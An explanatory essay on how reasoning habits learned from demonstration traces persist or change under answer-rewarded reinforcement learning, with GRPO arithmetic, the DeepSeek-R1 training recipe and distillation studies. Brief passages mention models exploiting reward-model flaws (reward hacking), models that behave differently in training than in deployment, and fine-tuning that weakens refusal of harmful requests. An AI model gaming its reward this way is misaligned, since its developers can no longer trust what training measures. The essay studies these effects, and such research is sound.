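# How Reasoning Style Learned from Examples Persists or Changes Under Reinforcement Learning on Answers

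## How reasoning models are trained, first on examples and then on answers

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. Developers usually train one in two steps. They first have the model imitate written examples of reasoning. Then they let it attempt problems by itself and reward it only when the final answer is right. Besides correct mathematics, the examples contain habits of style, such as a certain length and tone or phrases like "wait, let me check", and some express doubt or refuse a request. The reward in the second step does not depend on these habits, so anyone who hopes to teach a model good habits by example needs to know whether they survive that step.

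Both steps build on a base model, a network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model does not behave like an assistant. If a user types "What is the capital of Italy?", it may well continue with another quiz question, because quiz questions in its training data usually come one after another (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful.

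### What an example contains

A demonstration trace is a written chain of reasoning, together with its answer, that developers use as an example to imitate. Suppose a worksheet asks for a number that gives 40 after adding 3 and then multiplying by 4, and suppose the worksheet has an answer key on the back. An invented trace for it could run:

> Okay, let me undo the steps from the end. 40 divided by 4 is 10, and 10 minus 3 is 7. Wait, let me check that. 7 plus 3 is 10, and 10 times 4 is 40, so it works. There is an answer key on the back, but you asked me to solve this, so I won't copy from it. The answer is 7.

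The "Okay", the "Wait", the first person and the short sentences are style traits, meaning measurable features of the reasoning's wording or layout. A simple script could count them, and an editor could remove them without changing the calculation.

Working backward from 40 is a strategy for solving the problem. A trace in the same tone could instead have set up the equation 4(x + 3) = 40 and solved for x. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) built an experiment on this difference. They made up arithmetic puzzles in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers, and wrote two kinds of solution, one that applies the operations in order and one that undoes them from the end.

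Leaving the answer key alone suggests a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across situations. In a programming task, the same tendency might lead the model to write a real solution when special-casing the tests would be easier. But one trace is weak evidence for a disposition, since the sentence about the answer key could be mere wording. Finding out requires testing the model in other situations. Style and strategy can also be hard to separate. "Let me check that" is wording, but the recalculation after it is part of the method, and a model could learn to write the phrase without recalculating anything.

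### Imitation, one token at a time

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict the tokens of demonstration traces one by one. Write q for the question, o for the trace, |o| for its number of tokens, and π_θ for the model with parameters θ. The loss that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

averaged over all traces. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token of the trace, given the question and everything before that token. If the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.02 at the point where the trace has it, that token adds about 3.9 to the sum. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1. The big corrections go to words the model would not have produced by itself, and another writer's mannerism is just such a word.

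*DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts SFT and reinforcement learning into one formula, in which a coefficient scales each token's contribution to the training update. In SFT the coefficient is always 1, so the "Okay" in the worksheet trace counts as much as the 7. The question usually does not count. For example, the training loss for *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and web search, covered only the assistant's text.

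Writing long traces by hand is slow, so developers often take them from another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. SFT on a teacher's traces is called distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 as a teacher, fine-tuning six smaller models on about 800,000 samples averaging roughly 5,400 tokens each. Only a handful of those tokens state an answer, and the rest are the teacher's reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reasoning patterns in a teacher's responses from the subject knowledge in them. The loss above does not separate the two.

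SFT does not check whether a trace is correct. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the developers generated traces mainly with two models from other companies, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. For part of the training, they kept all the traces without filtering for correctness. They also applied this SFT stage after reinforcement learning for three of the models, so developers do not always follow the usual order.

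### Reward for the answer alone

In outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) there is no trace to copy. The model writes its own response to a problem, and a program checks the result, for instance by comparing the final number with a reference answer or by running tests on the code. The literature often calls this RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With a reward R of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, training maximises

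$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[R(q,o)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the share of problems the model gets right. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model π_ref, usually the model as SFT left it. β sets the weight of this penalty. The KL penalty is the only term in this objective that depends on how the examples were worded.

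The objective does not yet say how to change the model, and for that many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same problem and gives response i, with reward r_i, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that response and a negative one lowers it, with a clipping rule that limits how far one update can go. Take four responses to the worksheet problem:

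| Response | What it does | Contains "wait" | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undoes the steps from the end | yes | 7 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Solves the equation, slips on a sign | no | 13 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Undoes the steps in the wrong order | yes | 9.25 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Stops after dividing by 4 | no | 10 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

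What happens to the word "wait"? Under outcome supervision, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the advantage of a response to all of its tokens alike. "Wait" therefore gets a push of +1.73 in response 1 and −0.58 in response 3, and on balance this group makes it more likely. Nobody scored it. It went up because the one correct response happened to contain it, and had it stood in response 2 and not in response 1, the same arithmetic would have pushed it down. (The original GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, which has consequences for verbosity.)

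SFT trains the model to reproduce every word of the example trace, because each word counts toward the loss. Outcome-based RL scores only the final answer, but each update still changes the probability of every word in the response. Over thousands of groups of responses, these incidental changes may or may not cancel out.

The size of each response's advantage depends on how many responses in its group are correct. When three out of four are correct, the values reverse, so each correct response gets +0.58 and the incorrect one gets −1.73. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of favouring problems on which nearly all the responses are correct or nearly all are incorrect. When all the responses are correct, or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero. Kim and colleagues note that a hard question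 on which all eight sampled responses fail therefore has no influence on the update. The rewards can thus affect wording only through problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't.

The KL penalty should keep the model's wording close to the reference model's, but it's often very weak. In the simplified derivation in *DeepSeekMath*, the update for each token is scaled by its advantage plus β(π_ref/π_θ − 1). If RL has doubled the probability of "wait" at some point in the text, the ratio is 0.5 and the penalty contributes −0.5β. That is −0.02 with the paper's β of 0.04, and −0.0005 with the 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1, against an advantage of +1.73 in the example. This comparison slightly understates the penalty's effect, because advantages within a group sum to zero while the penalty pulls steadily in one direction. However, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model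 with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty pulled toward recent versions of the model and less and less toward the examples. Other researchers drop the penalty altogether, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), or set it higher, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues did with a β of 0.05. A finding that a habit survived RL is therefore hard to interpret without knowing β.

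### The recipe for DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of the two-step recipe began as an attempt to skip the first step. In January 2025 DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, which it had trained with GRPO directly from a base model, without demonstration traces. Its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. A response to a mathematics problem earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 if not. The researchers left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The run still rewarded one feature of layout, since a second reward, with equal weight, went to responses that put the reasoning between the designated tags.

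Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But the reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single trace. Nothing in the reward discouraged this mixing, and DeepSeek suspected that it came from the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages.

DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a small set of examples, which it called cold-start data. Its researchers gathered thousands of reasoning problems, sampled several R1-Zero traces for each, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of them in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek chose this style for its product because users found first-person reasoning more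 engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid pronouns, while R1 more often wrote "I". *DeepSeek-R1* says that the vivid patterns mostly reflect the company's own engineering and that users may trust them more than they should.

After the cold-start stage, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributed the gap to the small size of the example set. The first round of RL raised the score to 74.0%.

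During that round, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. The researchers tested it by running RL with and without the reward on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model that used the same cold-start data. Without the reward, consistency steadily worsened during training. With it, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores dropped slightly. This is only one model and one trait, but it's an early sign that training on answers can weaken a trait developers deliberately put into the examples, in this case single-language reasoning, unless they reward it separately.

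Two more stages followed. DeepSeek used the improved model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, filtering out traces with mixed languages or long paragraphs. It added about 200,000 samples on other subjects, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model, rather than the improved one, on the combined set. The final round of RL used rule-based rewards for reasoning along with two reward models, networks that score responses for helpfulness or safety. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model began to exploit flaws in the reward model, a form of reward hacking.

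### What commercial pipelines add

The released R1 is therefore not a clean test of how rewarding answers affects habits, and neither are later models. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls SFT followed by RL and on-policy distillation the standard paradigm. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own responses and learns to match its teachers' probabilities for each token. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then GRPO, and then used on-policy distillation to merge more than ten teachers into one model. During training, a model graded responses against written rubrics on tasks without a simple check, and each level of reasoning effort had a different length penalty. The reward therefore directly influenced length, and the final stage returned to token-by-token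 imitation, this time of models that had already gone through RL. The open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) also includes a stage of RL with a length penalty and a reward model that stands in for human preferences.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an exception, a released model whose final training stage used only verifiable rewards. Its RL data contained only prompts whose answers a program could check, to avoid the noise of a reward model. *K2-Think* (2025) describes another such system, trained with GRPO on nearly 92,000 checkable prompts after SFT. But most runs that reward only the answer are research runs, often on small models. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, for example, used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 2,048 examples for SFT and 1,024 prompts for RL. Such runs can isolate the effect of rewarding answers. They are a poorer guide to whether a commercial model will keep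 refusing harmful requests, because a safety reward may be preserving a habit that would have weakened under the answer reward alone.

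## Why rewarding only the answer can change how the reasoning is written

A correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning before it was terse or rambling. It seems to follow that outcome-based RL should leave such habits alone, and that developers can set a style with their demonstration traces and expect to find it in the finished model. This persistence argument has four premises:

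1. The reward depends only on the final answer.
2. Among the traces that the model samples, the trait is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.
3. The training algorithm adds no pressure of its own.
4. What holds on the training problems holds on other prompts.

If all four assumptions are true, the trait should be about as common after RL as it was after SFT. But any of them could be false, and the data would look different depending on which one is.

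A reward meant to depend only on the answer can easily end up depending on how the reasoning is written too. DeepSeek did this on purpose when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. It can also happen by accident when a run cuts off every response at a fixed number of tokens, because a long trace may never reach its answer. The sign of this is that two equally sound solutions earn different rewards because of their wording or length.

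If a trait of the reasoning style is related to correctness, it will be more common in right responses than in wrong ones to the same problem. Developers can measure this difference before RL begins, and if they find it, they should expect RL to make the trait more common.

Pressure from the algorithm is harder to spot. GRPO incidentally makes irrelevant words, like "wait" in the worksheet example, more or less likely. These changes cancel on average but may not cancel in a particular run. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to mark local errors in the positively rewarded responses of a small Qwen model during its first 50 GRPO updates. It found between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens inside such errors, depending on the checkpoint, and all of them received the same credit as the sound reasoning around them. The paper also found that, in a simulated task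 where the best action at each step was known, whole-sequence credit worked worse than step-by-step credit, and the gap widened with longer sequences and smaller groups. A trait that changes for this reason could become more common in one run and less common in another that differs only in its random seed.

In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) proved that GRPO and two of its variants will, with high probability, concentrate nearly all the probability on a single strategy if the learning rate is small and the responses are long. They define a strategy as a set of traces whose probabilities rise and fall together under training updates. An update on trace j with advantage A_j changes the log-probability of another trace i by roughly η A_j (U_i · U_j), where η is the learning rate and each U is the gradient of that trace's log-probability. In tests on mathematics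 problems, strategies defined this way largely matched recognisable solution methods. The theorem doesn't require the remaining strategy to be more accurate than the others, and in their experiments accuracy eventually collapsed under all five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty. A tone common to all of a model's strategies might survive this process, but a tone specific to one strategy will persist or disappear with that strategy.

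Finally, a trait could hold steady on mathematics problems and change in conversation. A model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update made on one kind of prompt can alter responses to another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. One of the rewards used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins, scoring outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. This shows that a verbal habit can spread beyond the conditions in which training reinforced it, though the reward scored style, so the episode does not test answer-only training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the related argument that two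 models can behave identically in training and very differently in deployment, depending on what motivated the behaviour.

### A habit that goes with right answers

We can calculate the effect of a link between a trait and correctness. Suppose that after SFT, a model checks its work in 20% of its traces, and that checking itself isn't rewarded. The traces with checking are right 80% of the time, and the rest are right 50% of the time.

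The simplest kind of outcome-based training is to sample traces, discard those with wrong answers and retrain on the rest. Out of 100 traces, 16 of the 20 that include checking remain, along with 40 of the 80 that don't. The share that include checking rises from 20% to 29% (16 of 56). The odds of checking rise from 20:80 to 16:40, a factor of 1.6, which is the ratio of the two groups' success rates, 0.8 and 0.5.

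If both types of trace keep their success rates after retraining, each further round multiplies the odds by 1.6. After five rounds the odds are 0.25 × 1.6⁵ = 2.62, so 72% of traces include a check. Overall accuracy rises from 56% to 72% because the model writes the more successful type more often, even though it has not become better at either type.

### What the KL penalty does to the calculation

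Most RL algorithms don't discard wrong traces outright, and the KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives what model such training would produce if it reached its optimum. The paper studies whether models stay safe and includes experiments on responses to harmful requests, but the mathematics applies to any trait.

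It helps to start with single responses. For one problem, RL looks for the probabilities π(y) of all possible responses y that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

subject to their summing to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has the solution in a few lines. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero, with a multiplier for the constraint, gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + R(y)/β + a constant. Taking exponentials,

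$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The odds of every correct response against every wrong one therefore increase by the same factor, e^(1/β). Two correct responses keep the same odds relative to each other, however differently they are written. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) contains a general version of this result, in which responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities from the reference distribution.

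This mathematical version of the persistence argument is weaker than the verbal one. A phrase keeps its frequency among correct responses and its frequency among wrong ones, but correct responses are now a larger share of the total, so the phrase's overall frequency moves toward its frequency among the correct ones. In the example, checking ends up at 29%, the same as after one round of filtering. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and hardly any wrong responses remain, so a smaller β can't change that percentage any further. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the corresponding result for GRPO, where the factor also depends on how often the previous version of the model was right, but is still the same for all correct responses, however they are written.

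Cho and colleagues get a much larger shift because they give RL less to work with. In their model, an LLM first picks a type of trace r, which they call a token path, and then writes a trace of that type. They assume that each type has a fixed success rate g(r), which training cannot alter. All RL can do is change how often the model picks each type. The same algebra, with g(r) in place of R(y), gives

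$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r)\, w(r)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}, \qquad w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, had proved this formula five months earlier. Cho and colleagues added what it implies for some other property of the traces. Let s(r) be the share of type-r traces that have a given trait, which they also assume to be fixed. After training, the trait's average frequency is E[s·w]/E[w], where both averages are over the starting model. By the definition of covariance, E[s·w] equals E[s]·E[w] + Cov(s, w), so

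$$\mathbb{E}_{*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

The change in a trait equals its covariance with the weight, divided by the mean weight. (The paper's main text has this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but the proof in its appendix establishes the equality.)

With β = 0.1, the weights in the example are e⁸ for checking traces and e⁵ for the others. Only their ratio matters, so they can be rescaled to 20.1 and 1. The mean weight is 0.2 × 20.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.82, and the covariance is 0.2 × 20.1 − 0.2 × 4.82 = 3.06. Dividing the covariance by the mean weight gives 0.63, so the share of checking traces rises from 20% to 83%.

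When a trait is statistically independent of success across the types of trace, the covariance is zero and the trait doesn't change. Cho and colleagues state this as a separate proposition. Independence requires more than equal average accuracy, however. Suppose that half of a model's traces are formal and half are plain. The plain ones are right 50% of the time. The formal ones come in two equally common types, one right 80% of the time and the other 20%, so they also average 50%. Yet under the formula with β = 0.1, 91% of the final traces are formal, because the most accurate type is formal and a type's weight grows exponentially with its success rate.

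When independence doesn't hold, the paper gives an upper limit on the change, the square root of the χ² divergence between the final and starting distributions over types (a measure of how far apart they are). In the checking example, this limit is about 1.6, which rules nothing out because no frequency can change by more than 1.

### Whether a type of trace can get better

The gap between 29% and 83% comes entirely from the assumption that success rates are fixed. If RL can pick out the correct completions within each type, non-checking traces become accurate too, and switching to checking gains little. Otherwise, the model can earn more reward only by switching. The five rounds of filtering depend on the same assumption, because a model that perfectly reproduced the traces surviving round one would make no more mistakes on that problem, and checking would stay at 29%.

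Chen and colleagues introduced the assumption based on their own experiments. They used a language model or a fixed rule to sort traces into patterns. To hold the pattern fixed, they then gave models from before and after RL the same partial response to finish. Success rates within a pattern "sometimes" stayed nearly the same, most clearly in a simple game of reaching a target number by addition and subtraction. They suggest that a model learns which pattern suits a question more easily than it gets better at carrying the pattern out. That seems plausible for a small model doing long arithmetic, but less so for a long run on varied problems, where the model would probably improve at both. The true result for most runs therefore probably lies between the two calculations, and finding where requires measuring success within each pattern.

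The value of β matters a great deal when success rates are fixed. Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a typical value, and Cho and colleagues trained with 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion one. At 0.001, an accuracy advantage of a single percentage point multiplies a type's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The formula then hands almost everything to the most accurate type, whatever mixture SFT had taught. Two common practices push in the same direction:

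- GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is about 0.5 in the example, so the accuracy gap of 0.3 counts as roughly 0.6. At the same β of 0.1, checking would reach about 99% instead of 83%.
- Resetting the reference model partway through, as DeepSeek did for R1, lets the odds multiply again from the new starting point.

Real training runs usually stop before reaching the optimum. Cho and colleagues, for example, stopped training early, so their models may not have come close to the optimum their theorems describe. The formula is therefore better for predicting which way a trait will move than where it will be when training stops.

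### How a useless phrase can spread

So far the trait has been helpful. Now suppose the word "hmm" appears in 90% of traces that include checking and 10% of the others, perhaps because the teacher tended to write it before rechecking a calculation. Suppose also that deleting the word would never change an answer.

"Hmm" initially appears in 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% of traces. It becomes more common as checking does, and after five rounds of filtering it appears in 68% of traces.

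| Training | Traces that check | Traces with "hmm" |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 20% | 26% |
| KL-penalised RL that can pick out correct traces within a type | 29% | 33% |
| Five rounds of keeping correct traces, success rates fixed | 72% | 68% |
| KL-penalised RL with β = 0.1, success rates fixed | 83% | 77% |

The word would level off at 90% once every trace checked, because it makes no difference among traces that check. The same process can remove a harmless phrase. For example, one that appears in 10% of checking traces and 90% of the others would fall from 74% to 32% of all traces over the five rounds.

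Before any RL, "hmm" appears in 33% of the correct traces and only 17% of the wrong ones, so a developer could easily mistake it for a useful habit. The difference vanishes among traces that include checking, but they would have to know to control for checking. A surer test is to add or delete the word and see whether accuracy changes.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses similar reasoning to give a general account of what drives AI behaviour. A computation inside a model gains influence when the behaviour it produces gets that computation reinforced, and it can often achieve this by aiming at something that only correlates with reinforcement. The essay is mainly about motives, but a disposition could spread by association in the same way. If the reasoning traces that include checking happen to come from a teacher that is careful about harmful requests, RL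 on mathematics might strengthen that care along with the checking. It might likewise strengthen carelessness if the teacher is careless.

The link between "hmm" and checking came from the demonstration traces, which suggests that developers could remove it by rewriting those traces. If 26% of each type contained the word, the covariance would be zero and "hmm" would stay at 26% while checking rose.

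In real traces it's hard to be sure that a piece of text doesn't help the model reach its answer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* studied models including R1 and R1-Zero, whose reasoning sometimes drifts into nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters before a clear answer. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible lowered accuracy by 53%. The cut also left the models with less reasoning overall, so the drop doesn't prove that the illegible text itself was useful. But it is a reason not to assume that a strange habit spread only because it appeared alongside correct answers.

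### Traits that never appear, and runs without a penalty

None of this can make a trait more common if the model never produces it. In the formula, a type with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, and GRPO computes advantages only for responses that it has sampled. A language model rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, but a very low probability often has the same effect in practice. With 1,024 problems and eight responses to each, a habit that occurs in one trace in 100,000 will most likely not appear in one pass through the data. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that many current models probably finish RL without certain reward hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them during training.

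Something similar seems to hold for problem-solving. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models, given enough attempts at each problem, solve more problems than their RL-trained versions, and concludes that RL mostly promotes solutions the model could already produce. If so, SFT matters even for traits that RL later selects, because it can make them common enough to be sampled.

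A trait can also be too rare at the start to take over during training. Chen and colleagues analysed how quickly the most accurate pattern takes over when β is zero. The takeover is fast if the model's overall accuracy is higher than the success rate of every other pattern. But if the second-best pattern also beats the model's average, it can delay the best one for a long time, and the possible delay grows faster than exponentially with how rare the best pattern was at the start. In any practical training run, a good habit that appears in only a few demonstration traces may therefore remain less common than a mediocre one that appears in many.

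The formulas also require β to be above zero, but many runs drop the KL penalty. Lou and colleagues, for instance, wrote their GRPO objective without one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to settle on a single outcome, and that the penalty only opposes that pressure. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which analyses training with unreliable checkers, similarly finds that the mix of good and bad reasoning settles at an intermediate balance with a penalty but runs to an extreme without one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes, however, that the penalty limits how much a model changes but not the direction of the change.

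There is good evidence on the other side, however. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics, science questions and tool use, rewarding only success and using no KL penalty. The model's scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, whereas SFT that reached similar performance on the new tasks lowered them substantially. They argue that because RL learns from the model's own samples, it tends to find a way of solving the task that is close to where the model started. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes RL's resistance to forgetting to its use of the model's own samples rather than to the KL penalty.

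If that tendency were perfect, the model in the worked example would end up checking its work 29% of the time, because among models that always answer correctly, the one closest to the starting model keeps the correct traces in their original proportions. Under Chen and colleagues' analysis, checking would instead rise to 100% if success rates were fixed and there were no penalty. So for these runs too, the outcome depends heavily on whether the model can get better at each type of trace or only choose between them. However, Shenfeld and colleagues measured benchmark scores, and a model could keep all of its scores on unrelated tests even if "hmm" came to appear in most of its reasoning.

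## What a model copies from another model's reasoning

SFT largely determines which habits are available to RL, and it can remove habits as well as add them. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measured how often a model backtracks, or abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. Qwen3-8B initially backtracked in every trace, 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. It was then trained on 40,000 chemistry traces by Kimi K3, which backtracked only 0.23 times per 1,000 tokens. After this SFT, Qwen3-8B's rate was 0.27, and later self-training raised it only to 0.33.

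Kimi K3 may have had little need to backtrack, because it could see each reaction's recorded product as it wrote and was told to be concise. The student seems to have copied the direct style of a model that could already see the answer. Other habits can also disappear during imitation, and SFT on long reasoning traces can even make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Distilled models beside models trained by RL alone

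A model could pick up a phrase like "wait" from a teacher or arrive at it through RL. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, compared the two routes using the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They fine-tuned it on R1's responses to 920 past AIME problems, including the roughly 15% of responses that were wrong. They compared the result with three models that other teams had trained from the same base using RL and no demonstration traces.

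The distilled model scored 61.2% on AIME 2024, while the RL-only models scored between 27.3% and 50.6%. The distilled model's wording closely resembled R1's, often using "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" and connectives such as "but" and "alternatively". DAPO-32B, the best of the RL-only models on that test, almost never used the hesitant words or "alternatively". It worked through numbered steps in a formal, confident tone.

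The base model wrote much like the RL-only models. RL had changed how often some mathematical terms appeared but had little effect on words the base model rarely used, as we'd expect if RL mostly selects among existing habits. Model size may matter, though. Hu, Lu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek saw self-reflection emerge when it applied RL directly to a 671-billion-parameter base model.

### Two teachers, the same problems

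R1's style is only one of the styles a student could learn. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected about 500,000 difficult mathematics problems and had two teachers solve each one: DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They kept only traces with correct answers and trained four students on each teacher's set, with the same settings and nearly the same number of steps. The students of gpt-oss did better in every case, as the averages over five mathematics benchmarks show:

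| Student | Trained on R1 traces | Trained on gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The gap remained when Li and colleagues raised the output limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens, and when they trained for up to 4,500 steps. This suggests that R1's longer traces did not cause the gap simply by making its student models run out of tokens or need more training.

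Training loss, the usual measure of how well a student has learned, was nevertheless lower on the R1 traces (0.2 to 0.3) than on the gpt-oss traces (about 0.6). Most of this difference comes from routine text. After Qwen3-8B had trained on R1 traces, about 75% of the tokens in those traces had a loss below 0.1, many of them in simple calculations. The tokens that were still hard to predict were mostly words that direct the reasoning, such as "perhaps", "another" and "probably" in R1's traces and "thus", "indeed" and "yields" in those of gpt-oss. The average loss on such words was similar for the two teachers (1.53 and 1.78), but R1's traces contained more routine text, which lowered their overall average.

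To see what the steering words did, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 label every step in 100 traces from each teacher as proposing a new idea, deducing something from the previous step, verifying a result or backtracking. Proposals made up 33.3% of R1's steps and deductions 62.0%, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% for gpt-oss. The next step after a proposal was another proposal 53% of the time for R1 and 34% for gpt-oss. R1 also took more steps per problem, roughly 260 against 113.

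The student models inherited this difference. On AIME 2024 problems, Qwen3-8B was 12% more likely to follow one proposal with another when it had been trained on R1's traces. In one example, about a parabola and its rotated copy, the R1-trained model wrote several "perhaps" sentences in a row without working out any of them.

Two further experiments tested whether R1's extra branches were useful to a student:

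- **Deleting steps.** The researchers removed a random 10% of the steps from every trace and trained new students. Scores fell clearly with the gpt-oss traces and hardly at all with R1's, where some even rose. With Qwen3-8B, the contrast held when they removed 20% or 30%.
- **Filtering traces.** They ranked R1's traces by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" or "alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 59.6% after training on the half with the fewest such steps and 56.2% on the half with the most. Removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered its score from 57.4% to 54.5%, so the gain didn't come from shorter examples.

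Filtering closed less than half of Qwen3-8B's gap to gpt-oss, so branching probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Discarding a trace also removed its problem from the data, so the two halves could have differed in their problems as well as their style.

Li and colleagues did not train their students with RL, and they tested only mathematics. Their results don't show whether answer rewards would reduce the branching, because the scores compare different students, whereas RL updates would depend on differences among one student's own traces.

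### How recognisable a teacher is

Some habits are distinctive enough to identify the model that wrote a text. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts stock phrases in 200 responses from each of three teacher models to mathematics problems. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used headings like "Step 1" in every response, about seven times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its responses, and QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "I've got this problem" in 17.5%. These rates describe the teachers and don't show how often their students use the same phrases.

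To test whether a student model retains a trace of its teacher, Rawat and colleagues used token probabilities instead of phrases. They measured how much more probable the student found text from each candidate teacher than an earlier version of the same student did. The true teacher's text should show the largest gain. The method identified the correct teacher out of four for all 19 students they had trained themselves. With one small Qwen model, 32 examples from a teacher were enough.

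The mark doesn't depend on subject matter, since the method still worked when students had trained on mathematics and the test texts were about code. But it seems to depend on the reasoning. When the researchers compared only R1's final answers, the method never picked R1 from the ten candidates for any of seven publicly released models distilled from R1.

Some of what students copy is unlikely to help them. OpenAI's o1 uses unusually many non-ASCII characters, and four students trained on its answers and summarised reasoning became measurably better at predicting text containing them. A developer can hide a teacher's usual style by giving it highly customised instructions. When Llama wrote its traces under such instructions, the method identified it as the teacher for only two of four students.

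### Whether the copied style does any work

A student model that writes "wait" as often as R1 may have learned to reconsider its reasoning or only to produce the word. To test this, Hu, Lu and colleagues blocked their distilled model from producing its most distinctive words, including "wait", "perhaps", "but" and "alternatively". The model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, about level with the best RL-only model. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, its score fell by only two points.

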